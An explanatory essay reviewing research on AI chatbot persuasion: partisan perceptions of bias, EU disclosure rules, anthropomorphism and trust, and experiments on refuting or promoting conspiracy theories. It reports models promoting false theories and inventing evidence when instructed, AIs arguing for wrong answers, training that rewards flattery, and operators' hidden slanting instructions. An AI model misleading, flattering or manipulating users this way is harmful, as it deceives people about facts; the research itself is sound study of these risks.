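When DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiments ended in January 2026, most people who hadn't seen a warning had no strong opinions about ChatGPT's politics. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think it was biased against their party. As politicians argue about AI, more people may hear claims that chatbots are biased before they use one.

Both parties have given their supporters reasons to distrust AI. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports that conservatives have accused mainstream chatbots of liberal bias, while liberals have worried about technology executives' closeness to the Trump administration. Trump issued an executive order against "woke AI" in government, and conservative social media companies have released their own chatbots. When the researchers gave seven chatbots political quizzes, the mainstream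 ones mostly leaned left, while Arya, from the social network Gab, gave conservative answers to almost every question.

People's reactions to ordinary answers also suggest a political lean. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), people evaluated answers from several AI models. Liberals approved of the default answers more than conservatives did for every model except Grok, although the lean varied between issues.

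Yet Republicans have recently warmed to AI more than Democrats have. Axios (2026) reported in May that 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats had become more positive about AI over the previous year. According to The Washington Times (2026), the two parties' supporters held similar views of AI companies in 2024. This suggests that attitudes depend partly on which politicians support the industry, not just on what chatbots say. But someone can like AI because it may help the economy and still think its answers are biased.

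Many Americans also distrust AI as a source of political information. In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a July and August survey of 1,036 US adults, only 7% had a great deal or quite a bit of trust in what chatbots told them about the government, while 71% had little or none. Chatbots were the least trusted of the 15 sources, which included businesses, social media and the president. Only 9% said they would be very likely to consider something factual because an AI had verified it, compared with 39% for information from a nonpartisan source. The last two figures should have been closer if people assumed that AI was accurate and nonpartisan.

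The survey doesn't show whether people distrust chatbots because they expect bias or because they expect mistakes. The Center Square's *Poll* has the same problem because its question combined the two concerns. It found in June 2026 that 57% of US voters had little or no trust in AI to provide "accurate and unbiased" information.

People who suspect bias disagree about its direction. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that tries to influence its users, and many wanted AI to be neutral or objective. Some complained of "woke" views and others of a white, male, European outlook. They suspected designers, companies, governments and religious bodies of introducing these biases.

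None of these surveys included the same question about AI's neutrality over several years, so they can't show how quickly opinions are changing. But their results make it risky to assume that people start out thinking AI is neutral. If more users come to believe that a chatbot favours the other party, the effect of the partisan warnings suggests the chatbot will persuade them less, even when what it says is true.

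### What European law requires chatbots to disclose

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required companies that provide chatbots to design them so that people know they are interacting with an AI. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published two weeks before the requirement took effect, explain it. One of its aims is to help people decide how far to trust what the system tells them.

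The notice must make clear that the chatbot is artificial, so a company can't just mention AI in its terms and conditions or call the chatbot an "assistant". The Commission expects one prominent notice before the first conversation to be enough in most cases, but says that riskier uses, such as health advice and AI companions, will probably need reminders. Companies can leave out the notice if the system is obviously an AI, but the Commission limits this exception to cases with almost no doubt, such as coding tools available only to professional developers.

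Article 50 doesn't generally require a chatbot to reveal that it is trying to persuade someone. The Commission comes closest to this in its guidance that AI agents, which carry out tasks such as booking travel or negotiating contracts, must disclose whom they are acting for. Voters contacted by a campaign's agent should therefore learn who is behind it. That might not reduce the agent's influence much, since Rauchfleisch and Jungherr presented all their conversations as campaign outreach, and people who didn't see the chatbot's instructions still moved about 13 points.

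The experiments suggest that an AI notice will do little to protect people who already know they are talking to an AI. It may matter more when a chatbot could pass for a human. In the experiment by Ballot and colleagues, the chatbot was more persuasive when people took it for a person, so a label might sometimes remove that advantage. Article 50 is also meant to prevent fraud and impersonation, which these experiments didn't study.

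Rauchfleisch and Jungherr propose requiring chatbots to disclose their persuasive purpose as well. They point to the EU's rules on political advertising, which require advertisements to name their sponsors but don't cover chatbots. A dishonest campaign could misstate its purpose, so they argue that regulators would need to be able to check the disclosures. People might also stop noticing the disclosures after seeing them many times. The general warning that Orchinik and Rand tested doesn't depend on a campaign's honesty, because a school or public agency could give it.

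Either approach could also make people more resistant to good arguments. The partisan warnings made ChatGPT less effective at correcting mistaken beliefs, and a public health agency that disclosed its chatbot's purpose might persuade fewer people to get vaccinated. People who learned what the campaign's chatbot was trying to do also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. Honest organisations might therefore avoid persuasive chatbots, while dishonest ones keep using them without disclosing their purpose.

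## Does seeing a self in the model make people more willing to accept what it says?

A chatbot becomes less persuasive when people learn that it has a purpose or favours the other party. People who see a self in it may suspect, without being warned, that it has a stake, so they might accept less of what it says than people who think of it as a program.

People who see a self in a chatbot might instead accept more of what it says, if they trust it as they would a friend. Or seeing a self may make no difference, if people care only whether the chatbot is competent. They would then follow a chatbot that seems intelligent, whether or not they think it has feelings.

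### Taking ChatGPT's advice

In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Clara Colombatto, Jonathan Birch and Stephen Fleming measured what people thought ChatGPT was and how often they followed its advice. In July and August 2024, 410 US adults answered 40 questions about countries' populations, such as whether Colombia or Germany has more people. After each answer, they saw what ChatGPT had supposedly chosen and could change their own. The advice actually came from people who had taken the quiz earlier, which let the researchers control its accuracy. It was right 62% of the time, about as often as the participants were on their own.

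Participants switched 58% of the time when ChatGPT disagreed with them. On average, they rated its intelligence at 59 out of 100, its consciousness at 22 and its capacity for experience, such as fear or pleasure, at 12.

People who saw more intelligence in ChatGPT took more of its advice. An extra 10 points in perceived intelligence went with an estimated 3 percentage points more switching. People who saw more capacity for experience in it took less advice, but the researchers called this link weak. In an analysis of individual answers, the link was even weaker among people who thought ChatGPT was intelligent.

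People who rated the chatbot as more conscious tended to take its advice slightly less (a correlation of −0.10). The data were about 50 times as likely if the two were unrelated as if people who saw more consciousness took more advice. This is good evidence that, at least on factual questions, seeing consciousness in a chatbot doesn't go with following its advice more.

People who attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT said they trusted its advice more in general (a correlation of 0.25), but they didn't follow it more in the quiz, so a survey about trust alone would have been misleading.

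Colombatto, Birch and Fleming suggest that people may expect an emotional AI to be volatile or biased. That is different from suspecting that it has a stake in the answer, and ChatGPT has no obvious stake in what people believe about the population of Colombia.

The study also can't show that people's views of ChatGPT caused them to take or refuse its advice. Frequent users of companion apps such as Replika attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT and took less of its advice, so something else about these users may explain part of the pattern. Half the participants rated ChatGPT's consciousness at 6 or lower, so the results provide little evidence about people who see a full self in a chatbot. ChatGPT also gave no reasons for its answers, and few people have strong feelings about the subject, so someone deciding whether to give up a political belief might respond differently.

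### Making the chatbot more human

Researchers can learn more about cause and effect by randomly assigning people to a more or less human-like chatbot. But Freire and colleagues point out that giving a system human-like features is not the same as getting people to attribute a mind to it. In the experiment by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, the full set of human-like features raised ratings for seven of ten traits, including feelings and empathy, but not for consciousness, intelligence or competence.

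Participants in that experiment also played a game in which they chose how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot, and their reward depended on the result. They entrusted almost exactly as much to the most human-like version as to the least human-like one (d = 0.002), and an equivalence test ruled out differences larger than d = 0.20. However, they sent more messages to the most human-like version (d = 0.25).

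Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that trust stayed the same because the chatbot didn't seem more competent or more likely to share people's goals. This fits the finding that perceived intelligence is correlated with taking advice. The result also suggests that seeing somewhat more feeling in a chatbot isn't enough to make people trust it more. But the experiment can't show whether seeing more consciousness in a chatbot would change trust, because the features it tested didn't make people see more. Entrusting points to a chatbot is also different from believing what it says.

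The overall result does not show the differences between countries. In Brazil, human-like features made people more engaged, more inclined to see the AI as a friend and more likely to say they trusted it. In Japan, one version had a human name, an informal tone and varied response times but no added warmth. People who used it reported less trust, were less inclined to see the AI as a friend and were less keen to use it again. The researchers suggest that people familiar with human-like machines may be quicker to notice when one seems inauthentic. But only about 100 people in each country used each version, and the researchers compared several outcomes in six countries, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

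Human-like features can also work against each other. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?*, an experiment on intimacy and trust, found that when an agent disclosed things about itself, the same words could help or hurt depending on how human the agent looked.

Chen and colleagues' companion video raised ratings of both the cognitive and the emotional capacities of language models. But people who watched it trusted the models' outputs less than people who watched the video about tools (4.31 compared with 4.77 on a seven-point scale).

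This result doesn't fit well with the idea that people trust AI more whenever it seems more intelligent. But the companion video may not have lowered trust. People who watched the machine video or no video fell between the companion and tool groups in trust, so the tool video may have raised trust by explaining what language models are good for.

In their second experiment, Chen and colleagues tested whether people would rely on answers from a fictitious AI system called Theta. Some answers contained contradictory claims, such as that people could scuba dive at a sunken city and that diving there was banned. People who had watched the machine video were less likely to rely on these answers. The same video hadn't reduced how much mind people attributed to language models, so it may have made them read more carefully without changing what they thought the system was.

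### Feeling understood and being convinced

If people accept more of what a chatbot says when it feels like a friend, feeling understood may be part of the reason. The best-known study of this feeling is *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (2024), by Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak. Participants described a difficult situation in their lives and received a reply from either another person or Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot at the time. The AI's replies made people feel more heard than the human ones did, but people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from an AI.

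The models have improved greatly since then, but later research has also found that labeling a reply as AI-written lowers people's ratings of it. Matan Rubin and colleagues ran nine studies with more than 6,000 people for *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025). Participants found AI-written replies more empathic and supportive when they thought a human had written them. In Festor and colleagues' study of relationship advice, the AI label made a smaller difference that was not statistically significant.

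The penalty suggests that people want somebody to understand them, and that well-chosen words can't fully make up for nobody being there. People who see a self in a chatbot might therefore feel more understood by it. According to *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of research on AI companions, feeling heard helps explain why companions reduced loneliness in some experiments. But people can find a conversation with a chatbot comforting without being persuaded by it.

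Kirk and colleagues measured how much people felt understood by a chatbot and how much they relied on it, which is closer to acceptance. Reliance covered acting on the chatbot's advice, using its information and wanting to discuss problems with it between sessions. They varied how strongly the chatbot sought a relationship and assigned people to talk about either personal, emotional matters or UK policy. The table shows how each change affected people's ratings, in points on a 100-point scale.

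| Comparison | Feeling understood | Reliance | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot sought a relationship rather than avoiding one | +10.3 | +2.7 | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Conversations were emotional rather than political | +3.5 | +8.6 | −4.3 |

A chatbot that sought a relationship made people feel much better understood but only slightly more reliant. Changing the topic had a smaller effect on feeling understood and a larger one on reliance. If people relied on the chatbot mainly because they felt understood, seeking a relationship should have increased reliance more than changing the topic did. The reliance score is only a rough guide to acceptance, though, because people with personal problems have more to discuss between sessions, and the score doesn't show whether anyone changed a belief.

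Other evidence suggests that a chatbot can persuade people without seeming especially warm. Boissin and colleagues found that a human-like writing style did not significantly affect how much people's beliefs changed. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) compared a chatbot designed to shift moral judgements with a control chatbot. The 53 participants didn't find the persuasive chatbot significantly more likeable or more convincing than the control. With so few participants, the study could have missed a moderate difference, but its result is a reason to measure beliefs directly instead of asking people whether an argument convinced them.

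Feeling understood may matter more when a chatbot agrees with the user. Ibrahim and colleagues suggested that this feeling helps explain why flattery still works after a warning. It is harder for a chatbot to persuade someone it argues against, because the person can feel understood and still think the chatbot is wrong.

### The dispute over human-like design

Companies have to decide how human their chatbots should seem before researchers settle these questions. Peter, Riemer and West (2025), in *The benefits and dangers of anthropomorphic conversational agents*, argue that telling people not to anthropomorphise language models will work less and less well. The systems write persuasively and empathetically, and people increasingly can't tell them from humans. Peter and her colleagues think the human-like behaviour is real and society has to deal with it, though they don't think the systems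 have real empathy.

Peter, West and Riemer (2025) expect humanlike AI to have some good effects. A chatbot can explain legal or medical information at a level that suits the reader, or tutor a student by asking questions. The danger is what they call "anthropomorphic seduction". In *Evidence shows AI systems are already too much like humans*, they give the example of a trusted companion that casually recommends a product.

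In that example, the company that runs the companion has a stake, but the user may think only about what the companion wants. A friendly companion seems to want only to help. Seeing a self in a chatbot could therefore lead people to overlook a stake as well as to notice one.

Peter and her colleagues want the law to require chatbots to disclose that they are AI, but they don't expect this to be enough. They also propose testing how human-like a system is. Companies would have to publish the ratings, and lawmakers could set limits for particular uses and age groups.

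Users tell chatbots highly personal things, which Peter and colleagues cite as evidence that people trust them. But this openness may have little to do with human-like design. In the study by Kirk and colleagues, people's comfort with sharing personal information averaged 68 out of 100 across all versions of the chatbot. The versions that sought a relationship scored only 2.5 points higher than those that avoided one.

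Other researchers would rather make chatbots less human-like. Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues (2025), in *Dehumanizing Machines*, look for ways to do this because of concerns that users will rely too much on the systems or become emotionally dependent on them. *Tool or Companion?* argues that warmth and personality encourage people to treat a tool as a social being. The user confides in the chatbot, which has nothing to lose and isn't accountable for its replies. The Common Reader's *The Simple Change Tech Bros Refuse to Make* (2026) blames the word "I" for turning a search for information into a relationship. But when Michelle Cohn and colleagues replaced "I" with "the system", people's judgments of accuracy and risk changed little.

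*Humanizing Machines* (2025) objects that this debate concentrates on risks. It says human-like agents help patients stick to their treatment and strengthen the bond between patient and therapist in psychiatry. Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues, in *All Too Human?*, say the effects of human-like AI are often benign but warn that emotional connections could threaten users' privacy and independence.

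Both the hopes and the fears partly assume that people trust a human-like chatbot more. Karami and colleagues, for example, list trust among the benefits and misplaced trust among the risks. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found no general increase in trust, but their participants talked about everyday matters such as food. The researchers call for tests involving persuasion and fraud. The evidence that human-like design increases attachment is stronger. Kirk and colleagues found that people were about 6 points sadder at the end of conversations when the chatbot had sought a relationship.

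The risk that users will grow attached to a chatbot is therefore a stronger reason to limit human-like design than the risk that they will believe what it says. A rating of human-likeness might help users anticipate attachment, but it could be a poor guide to how readily they will believe the chatbot. A plain, impersonal system that seems highly intelligent might get a low rating and still be very persuasive.

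### An experiment that would separate a self from a stake

There is still no study that varies how much of a self people see in a chatbot, separately varies whether it seems to have a stake, and measures how their beliefs change. Researchers could recruit people with a definite view on a policy, such as charging drivers to enter a city, and have them rate that view from 0 to 100. They would tell everyone that a chatbot was going to argue against their view, so that its intent to persuade would be the same for all.

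To vary how much of a self participants see in the chatbot, the researchers could have them talk to it every day for a week before the argument. For half of them, the chatbot would keep one name, refer to earlier conversations as its own past and say it cared about certain things. For the other half, it would have the same information but present it as stored notes, and it would describe itself as a program that starts afresh each time.

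A week may be necessary because smaller changes can fail. Stone (2025), in *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, gave 529 people news stories that described language models in either human or computational terms, and the wording had no effect on how much mind readers attributed to the models. In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026), giving an AI agent a human name had no effect by itself, while a human-like writing style had the largest effect. But changing the style of an argument also changes the argument, so the researchers should vary the style only during the first week, then have the same model argue with everyone under the same instructions.

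To vary what the chatbot has at stake, researchers could tell half of each group that the company will shut down this version unless it changes enough minds, and tell the other half that the company will keep it running whatever people decide. People who see a self in the chatbot would think the threat of a shutdown gives it a reason to want to persuade them, while the others would see the threat as just a product test.

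Participants would rate the policy again after the argument and once more a month later. The researchers would wait until after the first of these ratings to ask participants whether the chatbot was the same subject that had talked to them all week, whether the outcome mattered to it and what it had to gain. Asking earlier might put the idea of a self into people's heads. Participants would also rate the chatbot's intelligence, because the version with a self might seem more intelligent and be more persuasive for that reason.

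The table shows how far beliefs might move towards the chatbot's position under different explanations, using invented numbers.

| What affects persuasion | No self, no stake | Self, no stake | No self, stake | Self, stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only perceived ability, which is the same for all | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Warmth towards a self | 8 | 11 | 8 | 11 |
| Suspicion of a self that has a stake | 8 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
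| Both warmth and suspicion | 8 | 11 | 8 | 5 |

The last row shows why the researchers need to vary both the stake and whether people see a self. People who see a self move 11 points without a stake and 5 points with one. The average is 8, the same as for people who see no self. A study that ignored the stake could conclude that seeing a self has no effect, because its two effects cancel out in the average.

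The experiment would have to be large. If individual changes in belief have a standard deviation of 20 points, about 1,400 participants would give an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference between people who see a self and people who don't. It would take about 5,600 to detect that the effect of seeing a self is 3 points larger without a stake than with one, because the researchers would have to compare two uncertain estimates, each from half the participants.

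The researchers could tell another group that the company earns money for each person the chatbot persuades, while the chatbot gains nothing. If people who see a self in the chatbot then discount its arguments less than others do, seeing a self is distracting them from the company's financial interest. They should also include people who already use AI companions, since a week of conversations may not be enough to make a sceptic see a self in a chatbot.

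## What else explains why AI conversations change minds, and do they lead people to the truth?

People may change their minds because of what a chatbot tells them, regardless of what they think the chatbot is. A chatbot has information on almost any subject and can answer the particular reasons a person gives for a belief. If that is why people are persuaded, a human with the same facts should persuade them just as well.

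The 2024 study of conspiracy theories supported the idea. Costello and colleagues had 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory talk with GPT-4 Turbo, which either argued against the theory or discussed something neutral. The arguments reduced belief by about 20%, and the effect was undiminished two months later. Many psychologists had thought that conspiracy theories resist evidence because they satisfy needs, such as certainty or control. The researchers suspected instead that earlier corrections had been too general. For example, a leaflet about moon rocks would not persuade someone who believes the landing was faked because the flag seemed to wave.

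But participants knew they were talking to an AI, and it was polite, patient and wordy. Any of these things might have persuaded them.

### Taking the conversation apart

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested these possibilities by changing one feature of the conversation at a time. In the first of two experiments, 1,290 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed, and GPT-4 argued against it. The table shows how far their belief fell on a scale from 0 to 100.

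| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| Instruction to inform rather than persuade | 11.6 |
| Instruction to keep replies as short as possible | 13.8 |
| Introduction of the chat as a debate with the AI | 11.9 |
| Advance notice that the AI would try to change people's minds | 9.1 |
| Instruction to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the version without evidence differed reliably from the standard one. In that version, the AI still said the theory was false, but it relied on analogies, stories and appeals to sympathy, such as asking people to think of the victims of 9/11. It made an average of 0.7 specific factual claims per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

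In two more versions, the researchers measured belief differently. In one, participants rated a statement of the theory that left out their own evidence for it. Belief fell by 13.3 points, so people weren't just conceding that a particular piece of evidence was wrong. In the other, participants rated their belief before explaining their evidence, and it fell by 10.3 points.

If people changed their minds mainly because conceding to a machine doesn't hurt their pride, the AI that avoided evidence should have persuaded them too. However, people may need both good evidence and a partner they don't mind losing to. All the versions used an AI, so the experiment can't show how persuasive the same facts would have been coming from a person. The experiments that changed only the label address that question, and they found no general advantage for the AI label.

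Costello and colleagues estimated that advance notice reduced persuasion by 1.8 points, with a plausible range from a 6.1-point reduction to a 2.5-point increase. They could reliably detect only differences of 6 or 7 points, which is more than half of the standard effect, so a sizeable loss is still possible. Their result may therefore be compatible with the finding that a campaign chatbot lost about half its influence when people learned its purpose and instructions. The result for the debate version is just as imprecise, but it gives no sign that people became more resistant when they thought they were in a contest.

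The second experiment, with 903 people and the newer GPT-5.2, tested whether a conversation was needed. Belief fell by 14.6 points after a full conversation, 11.8 after a single message tailored to the person's theory, and 1.4 after a chat about something unrelated. The single message had an estimated 79% of the full conversation's effect, even though it gave people little chance to feel listened to and couldn't wear them down over several rounds.

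The arguments worked better on people who trusted AI more, but they didn't depend on high trust. When the researchers combined this experiment with the two from 2024, the arguments reduced belief by about 2 more points for each extra point of trust on a seven-point scale. Among people whose trust was well below average, they still reduced belief by 10.7 points.

The researchers also asked participants in the first experiment to explain their reactions. Those who had become less convinced of their theory mostly mentioned facts, evidence and logic that addressed their own claims, and far fewer mentioned the AI's trustworthiness or expertise. Those who hadn't changed their minds complained of insufficient evidence and also described the AI as untrustworthy or biased. Distrust may therefore stop people from accepting facts, even if trust alone doesn't persuade them.

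These answers are weaker evidence than the experiment. People were asked what they had found persuasive about the AI's comments, which invites an answer about content. Someone who found it easier to back down because no other person was there might not have realised it.

### The number of claims

The contest between AI and expert human persuaders also suggests that content helps explain why AI changes minds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to writing at human length and speed, it lost its lead over coached debaters. The limit also cut the number of checkable claims it made from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no significant difference in persuasiveness between AI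 and humans.

The AI also beat professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm by 5.9 points on political issues. In a separate experiment, each participant could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7. The researchers had told the AI to give concrete facts about what donations achieve.

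Volume can matter even though shorter replies worked as well as long ones in *Just the Facts*. The short replies still contained about 18 claims per conversation, compared with 26 in the long ones. Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuasion rose with the logarithm of the number of claims, so each doubling adds about the same amount. Cutting the claims from 37 to 12 reduced persuasion by 4.2 points. At that rate, cutting them from 26 to 18 would reduce it by about 1.4 points, far too little for *Just the Facts*, a smaller experiment, to detect.

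It isn't clear why making more claims is more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that each claim may add a little, or that a longer list is more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person. People may also take the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong, in which case they would be responding to the content without really weighing it.

The effects on political opinions also faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 participants rated the same issues again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. The effect on conspiracy beliefs lasted better, but that follow-up came after only two months, and people probably hear less about Kennedy's assassination afterwards than about political issues.

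### A chatbot that seems to listen

A considerate manner might make people less defensive. Hruschka and Appel tested this in two experiments with 1,035 Americans, reported in *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*. A chatbot openly labelled as AI argued against each person's most extreme view on gun regulation, the war in Ukraine, the budget deficit or energy. One version was blunt, while another hedged its statements, acknowledged the person's points and asked questions.

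Both versions made people's views less extreme than a chat about firefighters did, by nearly the same amount (d = 0.28 for the blunt version and 0.27 for the one that seemed to listen). But people felt warmer towards those who disagreed with them after talking to the version that seemed to listen than after talking to the blunt one (d = 0.55). They were also more willing to talk to someone who disagreed with them (d = 0.29) and far more willing to talk to the same AI again (d = 1.35).

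*Just the Facts* also found that the AI versions told to inform or to be brief did much less to build rapport but were no less persuasive. A friendly manner may still matter over time, because someone who enjoys a conversation is more likely to come back and hear more arguments.

*Understanding the success and failure of online political debate* tested single replies instead of conversations. A language model wrote counterarguments to the political views of 3,303 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. When the counterargument was respectful, used evidence, showed willingness to compromise and mentioned no party, the chance that a person answered thoughtfully and civilly rose from 24% to 47%. But the experiment found no change in their political attitudes.

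Single messages did change conspiracy beliefs, so the lack of back-and-forth can't fully explain this. The subject may matter more. A conspiracy theory claims that something happened, and evidence can show that it didn't. Participants in the debate experiment chose the political issues most important to them, and their positions probably depended partly on values that evidence can't refute.

### Talking people into conspiracy theories

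If facts persuade people, AI might be more persuasive when it argues for the truth. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An AI then argued for or against it. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false.

The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The ordinary version of GPT-4o had similar effects, raising belief by 11.9 points and lowering it by 12.9. On average, the AI moved people about as far away from the truth as towards it.

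People considered the AI about equally unbiased whichever side it took, so seeming neutral was no sign that it was telling the truth. In these two experiments, they also rated its arguments as stronger when it promoted the theory. That second finding is less certain, because the paper's combined analysis of all four experiments suggests the opposite.

In the third experiment, the AI was also told to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It was then much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories (belief rose by 4.6 points) but about as effective at refuting them (belief fell by 11.0). In about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote a theory, it failed to, and it often argued against the theory as it set out the facts.

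Even so, accuracy didn't fully protect people. In the quarter of these conversations where the AI's claims were most accurate, belief in the theory still rose by 5.1 points. An AI can mislead with accurate claims by leaving out other facts. For example, it can mention that governments have secretly experimented on their citizens, but not that the white trails behind aircraft are condensation.

The developers' choices mattered as well. In the fourth experiment, the researchers gave several newer models permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in a theory by 16 to 23 points when instructed to promote it. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory despite the same instruction, and belief fell by 14 points. Developers have released more models since then, so these results are better evidence that a model can resist such instructions than of which models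 resist them now.

The truth did have some advantages. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the AI argued against a theory, compared with 7% when it argued for one. When a second AI conversation corrected the false claims, belief fell to 5.8 points below its starting level. In the fourth experiment, hearing the case against a theory made people much less willing to share posts supporting it, while hearing the case for it had little effect. The posts were mock-ups, but people may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe.

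People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in both directions. Trust made them more open to whatever the AI argued but didn't help them tell good arguments from bad ones. Frequent users of AI were harder to persuade.

### Advisers who are always wrong

Frequent users may have learned from an AI's mistakes. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* tested how well people learn this way. In one experiment, 420 students answered questions about science, logic and probability, then reconsidered five of their answers with help from an AI. Some had a conversation with it, while others saw only its answer. For the first four questions, the AI always argued for either the right answer or the wrong one.

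On the fifth question, the AI always argued against the student's correct answer. Students were, on average, 95% confident in that answer. The table shows how many of the students who had conversations switched to the AI's wrong answer.

| | AI right four times before | AI wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|
| Students saw the correct answer after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
| Students did not see the correct answers | 38% | 48% |

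Students who saw the correct answers became much more cautious about an AI that had misled them. Without that feedback, the AI's record made no significant difference, and nearly half of the students dropped a correct answer in favor of one from an AI that had been wrong four times in a row. Someone discussing politics or a family quarrel with a chatbot rarely gets such clear feedback.

People also didn't learn from the feedback why the AI had been wrong. In an earlier experiment with feedback, participants thought a consistently wrong AI was about as likely to have made mistakes as to have been told to mislead them. In fact, the researchers had instructed it to argue for the wrong answers.

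A later experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers. In the first four conversations, advisers of both kinds argued for the right answer either every time or half the time, so none were consistently wrong, and participants always saw the correct answer afterwards. Across all the conversations, they ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with the human advisers 65% of the time.

On the last question, human advisers persuaded people 65% of the time when they argued for the truth and 33% of the time when they argued for a falsehood, compared with 78% and 63% for the AI. The AI's smaller gap between true and false arguments suggests that false arguments are harder to spot when an AI makes them, but the difference between the two gaps was not statistically significant. Human advisers succeeded least often (26%) when arguing for a false answer they had themselves rejected, and most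 often (74%) when arguing for the true answer to a question they had at first got wrong.

Nobody told these participants whether their adviser was a human or an AI. Nearly all who had the AI recognised it. Those with a human adviser split about evenly between guessing human and guessing AI, and their guess made little difference to whether they were persuaded (51% compared with 47%). This doesn't support the idea that people concede more readily when they think they're talking to a machine, though only 123 people had a human adviser.

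Knowing the subject gave people some protection against false arguments. Across the experiments, people who were 90% confident in their original answer were about 17 percentage points more likely to accept an AI's argument if it was true than if it was false. Among people who were 50% confident, there was almost no difference. People often ask chatbots about subjects they don't know well, which is when they are least able to spot a false argument.

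### Is it reasonable to lower one's guard?

Suppose the chatbot tells the man that a charge will discourage some people from driving into the centre, that fewer cars will mean less congestion, and that buses will therefore run faster. He can check for himself whether the conclusion follows, and it makes no difference whether the reasoning comes from a friend, a chatbot or a campaign leaflet. It would be a mistake to reject it only because he doesn't want to lose to his friend, and he gains something if the chatbot helps him avoid that.

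But the chatbot will probably also tell him that traffic fell by a fifth in another city that introduced a charge. He can't work that out by reasoning, so he has to look it up or take the chatbot's word for it. He also has to trust that the chatbot hasn't left out cities where the charge failed.

This distinction matters because facts of this kind seem to account for much of the persuasion. When people can't check the facts, accepting the content means trusting the speaker, so the finding that content changes minds doesn't show that people judge arguments on their merits and ignore the speaker. In the contest with human persuaders, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether people thought the persuader had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

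How much a list of facts should change someone's mind depends on how the facts were selected. Suppose the man thinks the charge is equally likely to work or fail, and the chatbot gives him ten real studies in which a charge reduced traffic. An even-handed chatbot might produce such a one-sided list 40% of the time if charges generally work and 10% of the time if they don't. The list is then four times as likely if charges work, so he should become 80% confident that they do. A campaign's chatbot would search for favourable studies either way. If it would produce the same ten studies 95% of the time when charges work and 90% of the time when they don't, he should be only about 51% confident.

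### Does the chatbot really have no stake?

A chatbot can give a slanted account even if it has no interests of its own. The company that develops it wants users to keep coming back, and may want to sell them things or influence how governments regulate AI. The company probably doesn't care about a city's driving charge. So whether a developer's interests are a reason for suspicion depends on the subject. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that developers could influence public debates by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

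The operator, meaning the business or campaign that sets up a chatbot for its own use, may have a more direct interest. It can give the chatbot instructions that users never see. The conspiracy experiments suggest that users may not notice the resulting slant.

Training can also create a slant without anyone intending it. Developers commonly train models to give answers that people rate highly, and people tend to like being agreed with, so training can reward a model for flattering its users. In the study of wrong advisers, flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success, even when the AI used it in its first message. The researchers didn't assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the success.

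A model trained to please people tends to agree with what they already think, so it should be more believable when it tells them they are wrong, like the criminal who argued for stronger courts. But this reasoning fails if an operator has told the chatbot to disagree, as the researchers did in most of the experiments on changing minds. A user who doesn't know about the instructions could wrongly take the disagreement as a sign of honesty.

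### What defensiveness protects

The best argument for lowering one's guard is that people who can't bear to lose a debate resist good points as well as bad ones, so they often hold on to mistakes. The conspiracy believers in *Just the Facts* began about 80% confident in their theories, so they had little to gain from defending them, and a chatbot with accurate information could bring them closer to the truth. Hackenburg and colleagues add that AI should be compared with the persuasion it replaces, much of which is also selective or misleading.

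People gain from being less defensive only if the chatbot is honest, and being less defensive doesn't help them find out whether it is. The experiments with false theories and wrong answers show that the same openness can make it easier for a dishonest chatbot to mislead people. Corrections worked well, but the researchers immediately corrected everyone who had been misled, which a campaign that uses a chatbot to mislead voters won't do. Resisting all persuasion is a crude defence, but it makes people harder to deceive.

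That reply doesn't justify resisting every chatbot equally. If a chatbot can move people about as far towards a falsehood as towards the truth, being less guarded helps them on average when the chatbots they meet are usually right. People can reasonably expect this when they choose a general assistant with a good record and ask it a factual question. They have much less reason to expect it when a chatbot contacts them first, or when nobody says who runs it.

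People can also stop worrying about losing an argument and still be careful about facts. The man can admit that the chatbot has made a good point and still look up the figure for the other city. He can ask for the best case against the charge, or put the same question to another company's chatbot. Checking may even be easier with a chatbot than with his friend, who might be offended if he checked everything she said.
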